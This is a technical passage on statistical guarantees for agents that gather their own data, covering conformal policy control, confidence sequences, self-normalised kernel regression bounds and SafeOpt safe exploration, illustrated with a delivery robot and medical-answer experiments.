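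Angelopoulos replaces monotonicity with stability. Leaving out each of the n+1 cases in turn, choosing a setting from the rest and recording the loss on the case left out gives n+1 losses. By exchangeability, their average has the same expected value as the loss on a new case. The instability is the amount by which this average exceeds the average loss at the setting chosen from all n+1 cases. Conformal risk control has no such excess if the loss is monotone. If the loss changes smoothly and its average crosses α steeply at a single place, the excess shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The excess can be large if the loss curve comes close to α at two distant settings, because removing one case can then move the choice from one to the other.

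The user can estimate the instability with the bootstrap, by repeating the calculation on random resamples of the calibration data. One test used 1,000 images and a classifier that could abstain when its confidence was low. The target was 90% accuracy on the images it classified, and the estimated instability was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with it. Learn Then Test was much more conservative. The formula of Aldirawi and colleagues gives a correction of 0.056 for 1,000 cases and 100 settings. That correction holds for every bounded loss, whereas Angelopoulos has not yet proved that the bootstrap estimate is reliable.

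An agent can also decide case by case whether to trust a model, instead of choosing a single setting. In *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, Bai and Jin (2026) calculate an e-value for each new case. Here, an e-value is a non-negative number E whose product with the unknown loss L averages at most 1. To keep the average loss from trusting the model within a limit α, the agent trusts it only if E is at least 1/α. In those cases L is at most αEL, and αEL averages at most α over all cases. This average loss counts every abstention as zero, so an agent that trusts the model in 10% of cases and is wrong every time still meets a limit of 0.1. A second version of the method instead limits the average loss among the trusted cases alone.

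### Clipping the new policy

In all these methods, the setting changes the loss on each case but not which cases arise. A new policy changes the agent's actions, and often no setting can make a given action safer. For example, if a cell can't produce a protein sequence, the engineer can't fix that by being more cautious. *Conformal Policy Control* therefore adjusts the policy itself.

The method needs a safe policy whose true expected loss is at most α, calibration data from that policy, and a new policy that engineers have optimised in any way they like on separate data. It combines the two policies by clipping. For a number β, which has nothing to do with the sensitivity constant of the previous section, the clipped policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

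min(new probability, β × safe probability).

If β is very small, the second term is smaller for every action, so rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 gives back the safe policy. If β is very large, the result is the new policy. For values in between, the agent can favour actions that the new policy prefers, but only up to a limit set by how often the safe policy chose them.

Suppose the robot's old policy, which passes quickly 10% of the time, is the safe one, and the new policy would pass quickly 80% of the time. The table uses the same 1,000 recorded encounters as before.

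| β | Slow, before rescaling | Quick, before rescaling | Share of quick passes | Estimated violation rate | Rate with a new violation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 10% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 33% | 6.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 50% | 8.5% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 60% | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% | 13.0% | 13.7% |

Like the extra B in conformal risk control, the last column accounts for the next encounter by assigning it the largest possible loss and the largest weight any action could have. At β = 2 this weight is 5, or 0.5% of the total. With only 100 recorded encounters, it would be 4.8% of the total, so the robot would have to stay closer to its safe policy.

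The search for β goes from cautious to bold and stops before the first value that breaks the tolerance. For α = 0.1, it would choose 2 from the values in the table, or about 2.6 from a finer list, which allows quick passes 57% of the time. Ordinary conformal risk control searches in the opposite direction and stops at the first success, so it can accept a bold setting that passed by luck even if more cautious ones failed. In the example with 20 unsafe policies, a search that started from the fallback would adopt an unsafe policy only if the first one passed, which happens 23% of the time. The average violation rate would then be 2.7% instead of 11.9%.

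Reversing the search doesn't always keep the expected loss within the tolerance. The paper constructs three loss functions for which the expected loss is one and a half times the tolerance even with the cautious search, because the choice of setting depends too strongly on which case is left out. The guarantee therefore includes a term for this instability.

To act, the agent does not need to calculate the clipped policy for every possible action. It can use rejection sampling, which means drawing an action from the new policy and accepting it with probability

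min(1, β × safe probability/new probability).

If the robot rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 2, it accepts every slow pass but only a quarter of the quick ones. Of 100 draws, about 20 are slow and 80 quick, so it accepts about 20 of each, which is the 50% share in the table. It needs 2.5 draws per action on average. If β is small, drawing from the safe policy wastes fewer attempts. A user who changes the tolerance can recalculate β without retraining either policy.

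Many training methods also keep a new policy close to an old one by penalising the distance between them. The strength of that penalty does not correspond to a particular failure rate, so engineers have to tune it by trial and error. Here the user specifies the failure rate and the data determine β.

### The guarantee and the agent's own smoothness

The theorem limits the expected loss of the policy that the agent actually chooses to

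α + max(α, B−α) × ε,

where ε is the average relative change in β when one calibration case replaces another. If B = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.118. The extra term allows for selection bias: the more β depends on individual cases, the more the choice can exploit their luck. In the robot example, if one more of the 100 quick passes had been a violation, the final β would have fallen from about 2.6 to 2.3, a relative change of 14%. Most replacements would change it much less, since most encounters are uneventful.

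The paper also proves a guarantee for settings that change the loss, but only if the loss changes smoothly with the setting. Whether it does depends on the world, and the agent may not be able to check. For example, if a robot must stay at least one metre from pedestrians, its loss could jump from 0 to 1 when its passing distance drops from 1.01 metres to 0.99, and any smaller change that crosses the one-metre line would cause the same jump.

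Clipping avoids the problem because β changes only how often the agent takes each action. If β rises by 10%, no action's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.1. The expected loss is an average over actions, so it can't jump either, even if some actions are harmless and very similar ones are disastrous. This follows from the formula for the clipped policy, and the agent can verify it from its own probabilities without knowing how pedestrians behave.

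Like other reweighting methods, this one assumes that an action in a given situation has the same consequences under every policy. So, unlike the margins in the previous section, it can't account for pedestrians who learn to avoid a robot that often passes quickly.

The guarantee also covers only the choice of β. If engineers run the whole procedure for 20 optimised policies and deploy the one with the best calibration result, they are again using the certifying data to choose. They need to either choose one optimised policy before calibration or correct for the extra choice.

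### Medical answers

The experiments with medical answers tested the cautious search but did not change the policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, had answered questions from several medical collections. GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged each claim against a reference answer. A filter then removed claims with low confidence scores, and the loss was the fraction of remaining claims that were false.

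The team used 70% of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over 25 random splits. At every tolerance from 0.5% to 10%, the cautious search kept the average share of false claims within the limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test and a version of conformal risk control that forces the loss to be monotone, and often many more. That version replaces each answer's loss with the worst value it would have at any stricter threshold, which is usually far too pessimistic.

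This is good evidence about a non-monotone loss, but it provides little evidence about an agent that changes its own data, because the calibration and test questions came from the same collections. The limit also applies to claims that a language model marked as false, and a doctor might judge those claims differently.

### Active learning with a tolerance of 0.2

In the second experiment, a learner chose which records to label from datasets on robot arms, wing noise and medical spending. The team marked some records as infeasible, mostly those with unusual combinations of features. A learner that seeks uncertainty prefers these records. The safe policy, which favoured typical records, was the rule that had selected the initial data.

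Conformal Policy Control held the rate of infeasible queries to the tolerance, α = 0.2, on all three datasets while the model's prediction error fell. On some datasets the final error was lower than without the constraint. The team suggests that avoiding infeasible records made learning more efficient. The simulation may have favoured this outcome, because it gave infeasible records noisier labels.

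The experiment started with 48 records and made ten further queries. Only a fifth of the initial records, about ten, were used for calibration. With so few, the new case alone uses up a tolerance of 0.2 once its weight exceeds 2.5 times the average, even if the calibration data contain no violations. The learner therefore had to start close to its safe policy and could move away only as it collected more data.

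### Sequence design and what a tolerance of 0.6 certifies

The third experiment used an artificial version of protein design. A small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a test function scored them by how much of the hidden patterns they contained. Sequences with forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible, just as some proteins cannot be made in a laboratory. The team first trained a safe policy on examples of improved sequences, then optimised it over 20 rounds with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer higher-scoring outputs. They chose this method because earlier work had found that it often produces infeasible sequences.

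Without control, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Conformal Policy Control kept it near the chosen limit while scores still improved. For tolerances above 0.6, the controlled policies slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible sequences.

A tolerance of 0.6 certifies that, apart from the instability term, at most 60% of proposals are infeasible on average. Out of 100 proposals, a laboratory could expect at least 40 usable ones, compared with fewer than 20 from the uncontrolled policy. This limit is sensible if a failed proposal wastes only a test tube and some time, but it would be worthless as a safety certificate if each violation could injure someone. The experiment shows that a user can control the failure rate and sometimes also improve performance, but it doesn't show that strict safety limits can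 be met without reducing performance.

Another simulation tested a standard optimiser, designed to learn its constraints as it runs, with and without Conformal Policy Control. On its own, the optimiser exceeded the tolerance of 0.4 at all three settings of its sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses. When Conformal Policy Control clipped its choices, it stayed well below 0.4 and earned similar or better rewards.

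### Exact weights and the approximations in use

After the first round, the calibration data come from several policies, each of which depended on earlier results. The theorem uses the exact multistep weights for such data, but the experiments used the faster mixture approximation described earlier.

The software also uses sampling to approximate the factor that rescales the clipped policy, and it replaces the largest possible weight of a new case with the largest weight among a sample of proposals. If the sample misses the most extreme action, the new case gets too little weight and the search may choose a β that is too large. The theorem does not cover errors from either approximation, so the evidence for the practical version comes from the experiments.

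In the sequence experiment, the contexts also changed between rounds. Each context was a starting sequence to improve, and in later rounds eight of the ten starting sequences were the best found so far. This violates an assumption used to derive the approximate weights, that contexts always come from the same distribution. The failure rate was still controlled in the simulation, but the theorem does not guarantee this elsewhere.

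### A safe starting policy and stable situations

The construction depends on a safe policy whose failure rate is already below α. Almost any existing policy may qualify if the tolerance is loose, but showing that a policy meets a strict tolerance can be most of the work. For a limit of 0.1%, it would take thousands of fresh runs of the frozen policy.

A strict tolerance also leaves little room to explore. With α = 0.001 and B = 1, the new case may hold at most a thousandth of the total weight. If the clipped policy makes some action five times as likely as before, the agent needs about 5,000 calibration cases, even if none of them contains a violation. The agent can shift towards actions the safe policy rarely takes, but if the safe policy never takes an action, the clipped policy gives that action zero probability for every β.

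The mix of situations must also stay the same. This is plausible for an assistant that answers unrelated questions, but not for a robot whose first turn determines what it sees next. Treating a whole trip as one action would restore the assumption, but then the likelihood ratios multiply over the steps, so the agent may be able to depart only slightly from the safe policy. The team suggests using a monitoring method to detect changes that the agent didn't cause.

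The guarantee is an average over calibration sets and situations, so the risk under a particular choice of β may exceed the tolerance, and the violations may fall mostly on one group of people. A Seldonian algorithm or Learn Then Test would limit the chance of choosing such a β, but would usually permit less exploration with the same data. For a robot that will use one calibrated policy for years, the added caution may be worth the lost exploration.

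## Bounds that stay valid when each query depends on earlier answers

Reweighting works only if the agent picks its queries at random with known probabilities. Another family of bounds stays valid under any rule for choosing the next query from the earlier answers. Choosing queries this way is called adaptive data collection, and it causes problems even for simple averages.

### Two coins

An agent tosses two fair coins once each, scoring heads as 1 and tails as 0. It then tosses the higher-scoring coin again, choosing at random if they tie. The table gives the expected final average of the first coin for each of the four equally likely outcomes of the initial tosses.

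| First coin | Second coin | Chance that the first coin gets another toss | Expected final average of the first coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 1/2 | 0.875 |
| Heads | Tails | 1 | 0.75 |
| Tails | Heads | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Tails | 1/2 | 0.125 |

In the first row, for example, the first coin has a 50% chance of keeping its average of 1. Otherwise, a second toss lowers its expected average to 0.75. The mean of the four cases is 1.75/4 = 0.4375. By symmetry, the second coin has the same expected average, even though both coins are fair and have a true mean of 0.5.

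This happens because a coin that starts with heads usually gets another toss, which pulls its average back towards 0.5, while a coin that starts with tails usually doesn't, so its average stays low.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under broad conditions. With two options, it is enough that raising an option's average never makes the learner less likely to pick it. With more options, they also require that the results of an option the learner passes over don't affect which of the others it picks. Every option's average is then too low in expectation, unless the option's results don't affect how many times the learner samples it.

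Other kinds of adaptivity bias averages upward. Suppose we toss a fair coin once, stop if it lands heads, and toss it once more if it lands tails. The expected fraction of heads is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, although the coin's true mean is 0.5. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) distinguishes sampling promising options more often, which lowers their averages, from stopping at a good moment or reporting the best option, which raises them. Both biases can occur in one experiment.

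Bias in either direction can be dangerous in a safety test. Let heads stand for a violation, and suppose a team retests whichever of two policies looks more dangerous. This makes both policies look safer than they are, even though it seems prudent. The expected measured violation rate is 43.75%, while the true rate is 50%.

The bias shrinks with more data, but often slowly. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards. One standard algorithm, UCB1, adds a bonus to each option's observed average, with larger bonuses for options with less data, and picks the option with the highest total. For two equally good options whose rewards have a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a bias of about 0.13 standard errors after 1,000 choices and still about 0.10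 after a million. An algorithm that explores more has less bias but more regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best option.

### Noise that the past cannot predict

We can avoid the bias in the coin example by working with totals. On average, the first coin gets 1.5 tosses and produces 0.75 heads, exactly half, so the total number of heads is unbiased relative to the number of tosses. The bias appears only when we divide heads by tosses, because the number of tosses depends on the results.

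This works because each toss is fair whatever happened before it. Using past results to choose which coin to toss doesn't make the next toss more likely to land heads. In general, the queries can follow any rule, as long as the noise in each new outcome averages zero given everything that came before, including the choice of query.

A running total of such noise is a martingale, a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its current value. A standard example is a gambler's wealth over a series of fair games. If the games are fair or unfavourable, so that expected wealth never rises, the process is a supermartingale.

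Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, bounds the probability that such a gambler's wealth ever reaches a given level. If the gambler starts with 1 unit of money and can never go into debt, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. To see why, let the gambler stop on reaching 1/α, and let p be the probability that this happens. The gambler's expected final wealth is at least p/α, and it is at most 1 because no stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one. So p ≤ α. For α = 0.05, the chance of ever multiplying the money by 20 is at most 5%, even if the gambler plays forever.

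Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) build a general approach to statistics on this idea in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. A gambler tests a claim by placing bets that would be fair if the claim were true. If the gambler gets rich, either the claim is false or something improbable has happened.

### A bound for every trip at once

The delivery robot shows how to turn bets into a bound. Let Y_i be 1 if trip i has a violation and 0 otherwise, and let r_i be the probability of a violation given everything that happened before that trip. A gambler bets that violations will be rarer than these probabilities imply. After each trip, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by

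exp(η(r_i − Y_i) − η²/8),

where η is a positive number that sets how boldly the gambler bets. Because Y_i lies between 0 and 1, a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma shows that this factor averages at most 1 given the past. The wealth is a supermartingale, so with probability at least 1−α it never reaches 1/α. Taking logarithms and dividing by ηt gives, for every number of trips t at once,

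average risk < observed violation rate + ln(1/α)/(ηt) + η/8.

A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with the stated probability. Ordinary confidence intervals each hold with probability 1−α at their own time, but the chance that at least one fails may be much larger than α. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) expresses the difference by where "for all t" appears, which for a confidence sequence is inside the probability statement.

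The engineer has to choose η before the first trip. Setting η to √(8 ln(1/α)/n) brings the margin closest to that of an ordinary bound at n trips. For α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the margin after 1,000 trips is 3.9 percentage points, exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a test with a fixed length of 1,000 trips. Unlike that test, this method also gives valid bounds at every other time. But the margin never falls below η/8, which is 1.9 points here.

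Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give bounds whose margins shrink towards zero. For outcomes between 0 and 1, one of them becomes

observed average ± 0.85 √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/t).

| Trips | Ordinary Hoeffding bound, fixed length | Simple sequence planned for 1,000 trips | Shrinking sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
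| 1,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 |

The margins are in percentage points for α = 0.05. The last column covers errors in both directions, while the other columns cover only one, so the comparison slightly favours the other columns. Howard and colleagues recommend this formula mainly for its simplicity. Their best numerical version gave intervals no more than twice as wide as a standard fixed-sample interval as the sample grew by a factor of 100,000.

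### Stopping and changing course

With a confidence sequence, the engineers can look at the results after every trip and stop whenever they like. If all the bounds hold, the one at the stopping time holds too, however they chose that time. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) states that the two guarantees are equivalent, so bounds that are valid at every stopping time are also valid at all times together.

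If someone recalculates an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every observation, it will eventually exclude the true value. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

The engineers can also change the policy after any trip without invalidating the bound, because the gambler's next bet is fair given the past, which includes the decision to change. The bound is on the average of r_i over the trips the robot actually made, so the trips don't need to resemble each other. A robot that updates its policy every evening can have a valid certificate for its average risk so far.

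But that certificate covers only those trips. If the robot makes 1,000 careful trips and then adopts a reckless policy, the bound on its average risk over those 1,000 trips is still correct, and it doesn't limit the risk of later trips. If the engineers freeze the policy and the mix of situations stays the same, r_i is constant, and the bound also applies to future trips.

Engineers often monitor several quantities and pay attention to whichever looks worst. In *The Cost of Adaptivity*, Shihab and Habib (2026) worked out how wide the margin must be to allow this for M independent quantities with normally distributed noise. If someone may choose both the quantity and the time after seeing all the data, the square of the margin must grow in proportion to log M + log log T, where T is the number of observations. The log log term grows very slowly, so monitoring for longer widens the margin only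 slightly. In their monitoring experiment, an ordinary interval contained the true value only 30% of the time when an analyst could choose the worst moment for a single quantity, and never when there were ten or more quantities.

### From separate options to a whole function

A separate confidence sequence for each option works if the agent has only a few options and tries each one many times. A robot that can choose any speed and any passing distance will never try most combinations. Bounding the risk of an untried combination requires an assumption about how the outcomes of different combinations are related.

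Linear regression assumes that the average outcome is a weighted sum of known features of the input. Kernel regression allows curved functions. The kernel is a formula that gives how strongly the values at two inputs are related, so from a measurement at 2 metres per second the agent may learn much about the value at 2.1 and little about the value at 5. The agent fits a Gaussian process, a model that gives a prediction and a standard deviation at every input.

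The main bound for this setting grew out of work by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues on linear regression in 2011. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, state the kernel form. With probability at least 1−δ, for every number of queries n and every input x,

|f(x) − μ_n(x)| ≤ (B + (R/λ) √(2 log(1/δ) + γ_n)) σ_n(x).

The symbols have these meanings:

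- f(x) is the true average outcome at input x.
- μ_n(x) and σ_n(x) are the model's prediction and standard deviation at x after n queries.
- B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of its size and roughness under the chosen kernel.
- R limits the size of the noise, which must be sub-Gaussian, meaning that large values are at least as rare as for a normal distribution with standard deviation R.
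- λ is the regularisation parameter. A larger λ makes the model trust each measurement less and produce a smoother curve.
- δ is the probability that the bound fails anywhere, at any time.
- γ_n is the maximal information gain, which measures how much n measurements could reveal about the function if someone placed them as informatively as possible.

γ_n is the largest possible value of log det(I + K/λ²), where K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of queried inputs and det is the determinant. It depends on the kernel and the set of allowed inputs, not on the outcomes. Some authors define it with an extra factor of one half.

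Statisticians call the bound self-normalised because it measures the error in units of σ_n(x), which depends on where the agent queried. The proof again uses a gambler. Errors in a regression can lean in many directions, and the gambler doesn't know in advance which one to bet on, so he divides his initial money among bets in all directions. His total wealth is still a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies. Dividing the money widens the bound through the term γ_n.

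For a machine with a single setting, where B = 1, R = λ = 0.1 and the kernel value is 1, 100 measurements give γ = ln(1 + 100/0.01) = 9.2 and a model standard deviation σ of 0.01. With δ = 0.05, the multiplier on σ is 1 + √(6.0 + 9.2) = 4.9, so the error is at most 0.049. If the machine has ten unrelated settings, the most informative plan for 100 measurements takes ten at each setting, which raises γ to 69 and the multiplier to 9.7. Related settings give a lower γ because measuring one provides some information about the others.

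For linear regression with d features, γ grows at most in proportion to d log n. It can grow much faster for Matérn kernels, a common family whose parameter ν sets how smooth the functions are. For these kernels, γ can grow roughly as fast as n^(d/(2ν+d)), where d is now the number of input dimensions. With two inputs and ν = 2.5, collecting 100 times as much data can nearly quadruple γ, which nearly doubles the multiplier. The interval still narrows if σ falls faster than the multiplier rises.

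These intervals are often wider than necessary. In *Near-Optimal Inference in Adaptive Linear Regression*, Khamaru, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) simulated 1,000 runs of a bandit algorithm with two equally good options. One-sided intervals from ordinary least squares missed the true value far too often in one direction. Intervals based on the 2011 bound contained the true value in every run, at every confidence level tested. The team's own method, which adjusts the estimate to remove the distortion, gave narrower intervals with about the intended coverage, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

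### The price of adaptivity

If all the queries are fixed in advance and the noise is normal, the error of a least-squares prediction is at most √(2 log(2/δ)) standard deviations with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this is 2.7 standard deviations, regardless of the number of features. The self-normalised bound adds γ. This extra term may come from a weakness in the proof, or adaptive choice may make the data less informative.

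Khamaru and colleagues showed that this loss can be unavoidable. They took the squared error for one coefficient, or one fixed combination of coefficients, and divided it by the variance that least squares would report. When queries are fixed in advance and the noise variance is 1, this ratio averages 1. For d ≥ 2 features and a large enough number of observations n, they proved that some adaptive query rule forces the ratio up to at least a constant times d log n, whatever method the analyst uses and even if the analyst knows the rule. With a single feature, this lower bound grows only like log log n.

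The result concerns the worst query rule, and many rules are less harmful. In *Statistical Limits of Adaptive Linear Models*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) considered data in which only k of the d features depend on the past, while the rest are independent draws. The squared error for the adaptive features then grows like k log n instead of d log n. They suggest applying this to medical treatment, where a patient's record may contain hundreds of measurements but a doctor's choice may depend on only a few.

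Lattimore's 2023 paper *A Lower Bound for Linear and Kernel Regression with Adaptive Covariates* shows how a query rule can hide information. His example has two equally likely worlds. In the first, every outcome is pure noise. In the second, the average outcome is a + φb, where a and b are the inputs and φ is an unknown number. The analyst wants to know the coefficient of a, which is 0 in the first world and 1 in the second.

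Let b always equal 1. At each step, the rule sets a to minus the current estimate of φ. The predicted outcome in the second world is then zero, the same as in the first, so the data never distinguish the two worlds. The best guess for the coefficient stays at one half, which is always wrong by one half. The inputs still vary, so the regression's reported standard deviation keeps falling even though the error stays the same.

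Lattimore proved this for continuous time, in which the agent adjusts its query at every instant. There, the self-normalised bound cannot in general be improved by more than a constant factor, and for one kernel it is tight up to logarithmic factors. He also simulated the two-input example in discrete time, with 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps each. The true coefficient was 0, but the estimates clustered around 1.

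Real agents make separate queries, so this left open a problem that Sattar Vakili and colleagues had posed in 2021. They asked whether √γ could be replaced by a term that grows only like a power of log n. Hu and Simchi-Levi proved in November 2026 that for some kernels it cannot. Their kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in one input and a periodic kernel in another, and both inputs stay within fixed limits. The query rule moves the second input through a fixed list of values and uses past errors to steer the first. At a test point chosen before any data arrive, the error is at least a constant times

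(B + (R/λ)√γ_n) σ_n

with probability at least 6/11, once n is large enough. This matches the known upper bound up to a constant factor.

The size of the effect depends on how smooth the periodic part is. At one level of smoothness that the theorem allows, the required multiplier grows like the fourth root of n, so 10,000 times as much data makes it ten times as large. Adjusting the multiplier to the observed data does not help in this example, because any such interval with the right coverage must still be that wide with probability at least 6/11 − δ.

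This settles the 2021 problem in the worst case over kernels, but not for each kernel separately. The proof depends on the linear part, which the query rule can steer. Nobody knows whether the same argument works for a Matérn kernel alone or for the very smooth squared exponential kernel. A better bound could make a large difference for rough Matérn functions, but it would gain less for the squared exponential kernel, where γ grows only like a power of log n. An engineer who uses either kernel today has to include √γ to have a proof that covers every query rule, although a smaller multiplier may be enough.

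### Avoiding the price

An agent can avoid much of the extra interval width by limiting how its queries depend on the noise. For example, it can choose a whole batch of queries before seeing any of their outcomes, then calculate the intervals from that batch alone. The queries then don't depend on the noise within the batch, so the narrower fixed-design intervals apply.

The gain can determine whether a guarantee is useful. GP-UCB, the standard algorithm for kernel bandits, queries the input with the highest upper confidence limit. Its usual regret bound grows like γ√N over N queries, while methods that use batches or similar techniques achieve √(γN). For N = 10,000 and γ = 50, the bounds are 5,000 and about 700, ignoring constants and logarithms. If γ grows as fast as √N, the first bound grows as fast as N and no longer guarantees that the agent learns anything.

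An agent can also query wherever the model's standard deviation is highest. With a fixed kernel and λ, this standard deviation depends only on where the earlier queries were, not on their outcomes, so the agent could write down its whole list of queries in advance. Its confidence bounds therefore don't need to be wider to account for adaptivity, but it can't concentrate on promising inputs or avoid ones that have turned out to be dangerous.

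### Compared with conformal bounds

Conformal prediction with likelihood-ratio weights and the self-normalised bound both work when an agent chooses its own queries. They both assume that the relationship between input and outcome stays fixed, but their other assumptions are nearly opposite.

The conformal method makes no assumption about the shape of that link or the noise, but it requires the probability of every query. The self-normalised bound allows any query rule, including one that is deterministic, unknown to the analyst or designed to mislead. It also covers all inputs and all times with a single failure probability δ, so an agent that makes 70 queries doesn't need to divide δ by 70. However, it bounds the average outcome at an input, while a conformal interval covers the next outcome, including its noise.

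To use these bounds, the engineer has to supply a kernel, B and R. The noise limit, R, is easier to check. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) gives a method that estimates the noise as the data arrive and keeps the bounds valid at every step. In its experiment, the agent started with a noise limit of 1 when the true value was 0.1, and its intervals narrowed as it collected observations.

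No finite set of measurements can verify B, the assumed limit on the function's roughness. A function may be flat at every input the agent has tried and have a narrow spike between two of them, and only B rules this out. If the true norm in the single-setting example were 5 instead of 1, the multiplier would have to be 8.9 instead of 4.9, and an engineer who assumed 1 might get no warning. Adaptive queries can also amplify the misfit if the function lies slightly outside the assumed class. In a linear model with d features, a model error of size ε can become a prediction error of about √d × ε.

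The condition on the noise can also fail. If the robot's log loses the records of trips that end in a crash, the recorded noise no longer averages zero.

These assumptions are most plausible for physical systems with a few inputs and a response that engineers know to be smooth. In such systems, an agent can use the bounds to decide which untried actions are safe enough to test. The assumptions are much harder to defend for a large neural network that acts on text, because nobody knows a value for B or a suitable kernel. Ville's inequality requires neither, and it also supports bounds for Bayesian agents that weigh a list of competing hypotheses.

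## Safe exploration with Gaussian processes

An agent can use the kernel bounds of the previous section to gradually widen the range of actions it tries. It starts from a few actions that are known to be safe, measures their outcomes and calculates how bad similar actions could be. If even the worst case is acceptable, the agent may try those actions, and the new measurements let it consider actions further away. The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Its certificate guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ, the agent never tries an unsafe action during the whole run.

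### Gaussian process regression

Suppose engineers are tuning a delivery robot's steering controller by adjusting one parameter between 0 and 10. They score each test drive by how well the robot follows its path. A value with an average score below 50 is unsafe because the robot may swerve into the road. The engineers must find the value with the highest average score without testing any unsafe ones.

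A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. The engineers choose its mean and kernel before collecting data. Here the mean is 60 at every setting, the standard deviation is 10, and the kernel gives a correlation of 0.6 between the average scores of two settings 1.6 apart. Scores from repeated drives at one setting have a standard deviation of 5.

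The robot drives six times at setting 3 and scores 72.5 on average. Regression then combines this result with the initial distribution. The initial variance is 100 and the average of six drives has a noise variance of 25/6 = 4.2, so the prediction for setting 3 moves 100/104.2, or 96%, of the way from 60 to 72.5. The new prediction is 72, with a standard deviation of 2. At setting 4.6, the correlation with setting 3 is only 0.6, so the prediction moves 58% of the way, to 67, and the standard deviation is still 8.1.

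### One expansion step

SafeOpt also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how steeply the function can rise or fall. Suppose the average score changes by at most 10 points per unit of the setting. Each round has four steps:

1. For every setting, calculate an interval that extends a chosen number of standard deviations on either side of the prediction. If an earlier interval was tighter at either end, keep the tighter limit.
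2. Add a setting to the safe set if the lower limit at some setting already in the set, minus L times the distance between the two, is at least the safety threshold.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that could still be the best and those where a good result could make the set larger.
4. Of all these, try the setting with the widest interval.

With a multiplier of 3, the interval at setting 3 runs from 66 to 78. In the worst case, the score there is 66 and falls by 10 points per unit in both directions, so it stays at or above 50 within 1.6 units of setting 3. The safe set therefore grows from the single setting 3 to the range from 1.4 to 4.6.

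The intervals are widest at the two ends of this range, furthest from the data. At 4.6 the interval runs from 43 to 91. The regression alone would not certify this setting, because 43 is below 50, but the Lipschitz constant does. The setting could also be the best one, and a score near 91 would certify settings up to 8.7. Suppose the robot makes six drives there and averages 80.8. The new interval runs from 74 to 86, which extends the safe set by 2.4 units, to 7.0.

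The safe set can't expand across a range of settings with scores below 50, so the robot will never find a better setting that lies beyond one. Sui and colleagues therefore compared SafeOpt only with the best setting it can reach safely. They proved that SafeOpt finds a setting whose score is within ε of that setting's score after a limited number of queries. The limit grows with the number of reachable settings and at least quadruples when ε is halved.

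### What the certificate assumes

The safety proof assumes that every interval contains the true average score and that the first setting is safe. Step 2 adds a setting to the safe set only if the lower limit at an earlier safe setting, minus the largest possible drop between the two settings, is at least 50. The new setting's true average score is at least as high as this difference, so it is also safe. So no unsafe setting can enter the set, whatever rule the agent uses to choose among safe ones. The proof doesn't require the next setting to come from the same distribution as the earlier ones.

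The proof instead relies on five assumptions:

- At least one starting setting is truly safe.
- The function belongs to the space of functions that the kernel can represent.
- Its norm in that space, the measure of size and roughness from the previous section, is at most a known number B.
- The noise averages zero given the past and has a known limit.
- The Lipschitz constant is correct.

The function must also stay the same between drives, so tyre wear or pedestrians who react to the robot's earlier behaviour would undermine the certificate. The threshold applies to the average score, so a setting that averages 51 is safe by this definition, although a single drive may score 46.

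The multiplier determines the probability that the certificate holds. The 3 in the example was chosen for convenience. If B is 2.5 and δ is 0.05, the self-normalised bound gives a multiplier of 5.5 after the first six drives. This lowers the lower limit at setting 3 from 66 to 61, and the safe set ends at 4.1 instead of 4.6. If the true average at setting 3 were 62, the score at setting 4.6 could be as low as 46, and a robot using a multiplier of 3 would have tried that setting.

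The formula in the 2015 paper is also valid, but it contains a factor of 300 and the cube of a logarithm. For the same six drives, it gives a multiplier of at least 230 and an interval of at least 460 points on either side of 72, which is too wide for any robot to expand its safe set.

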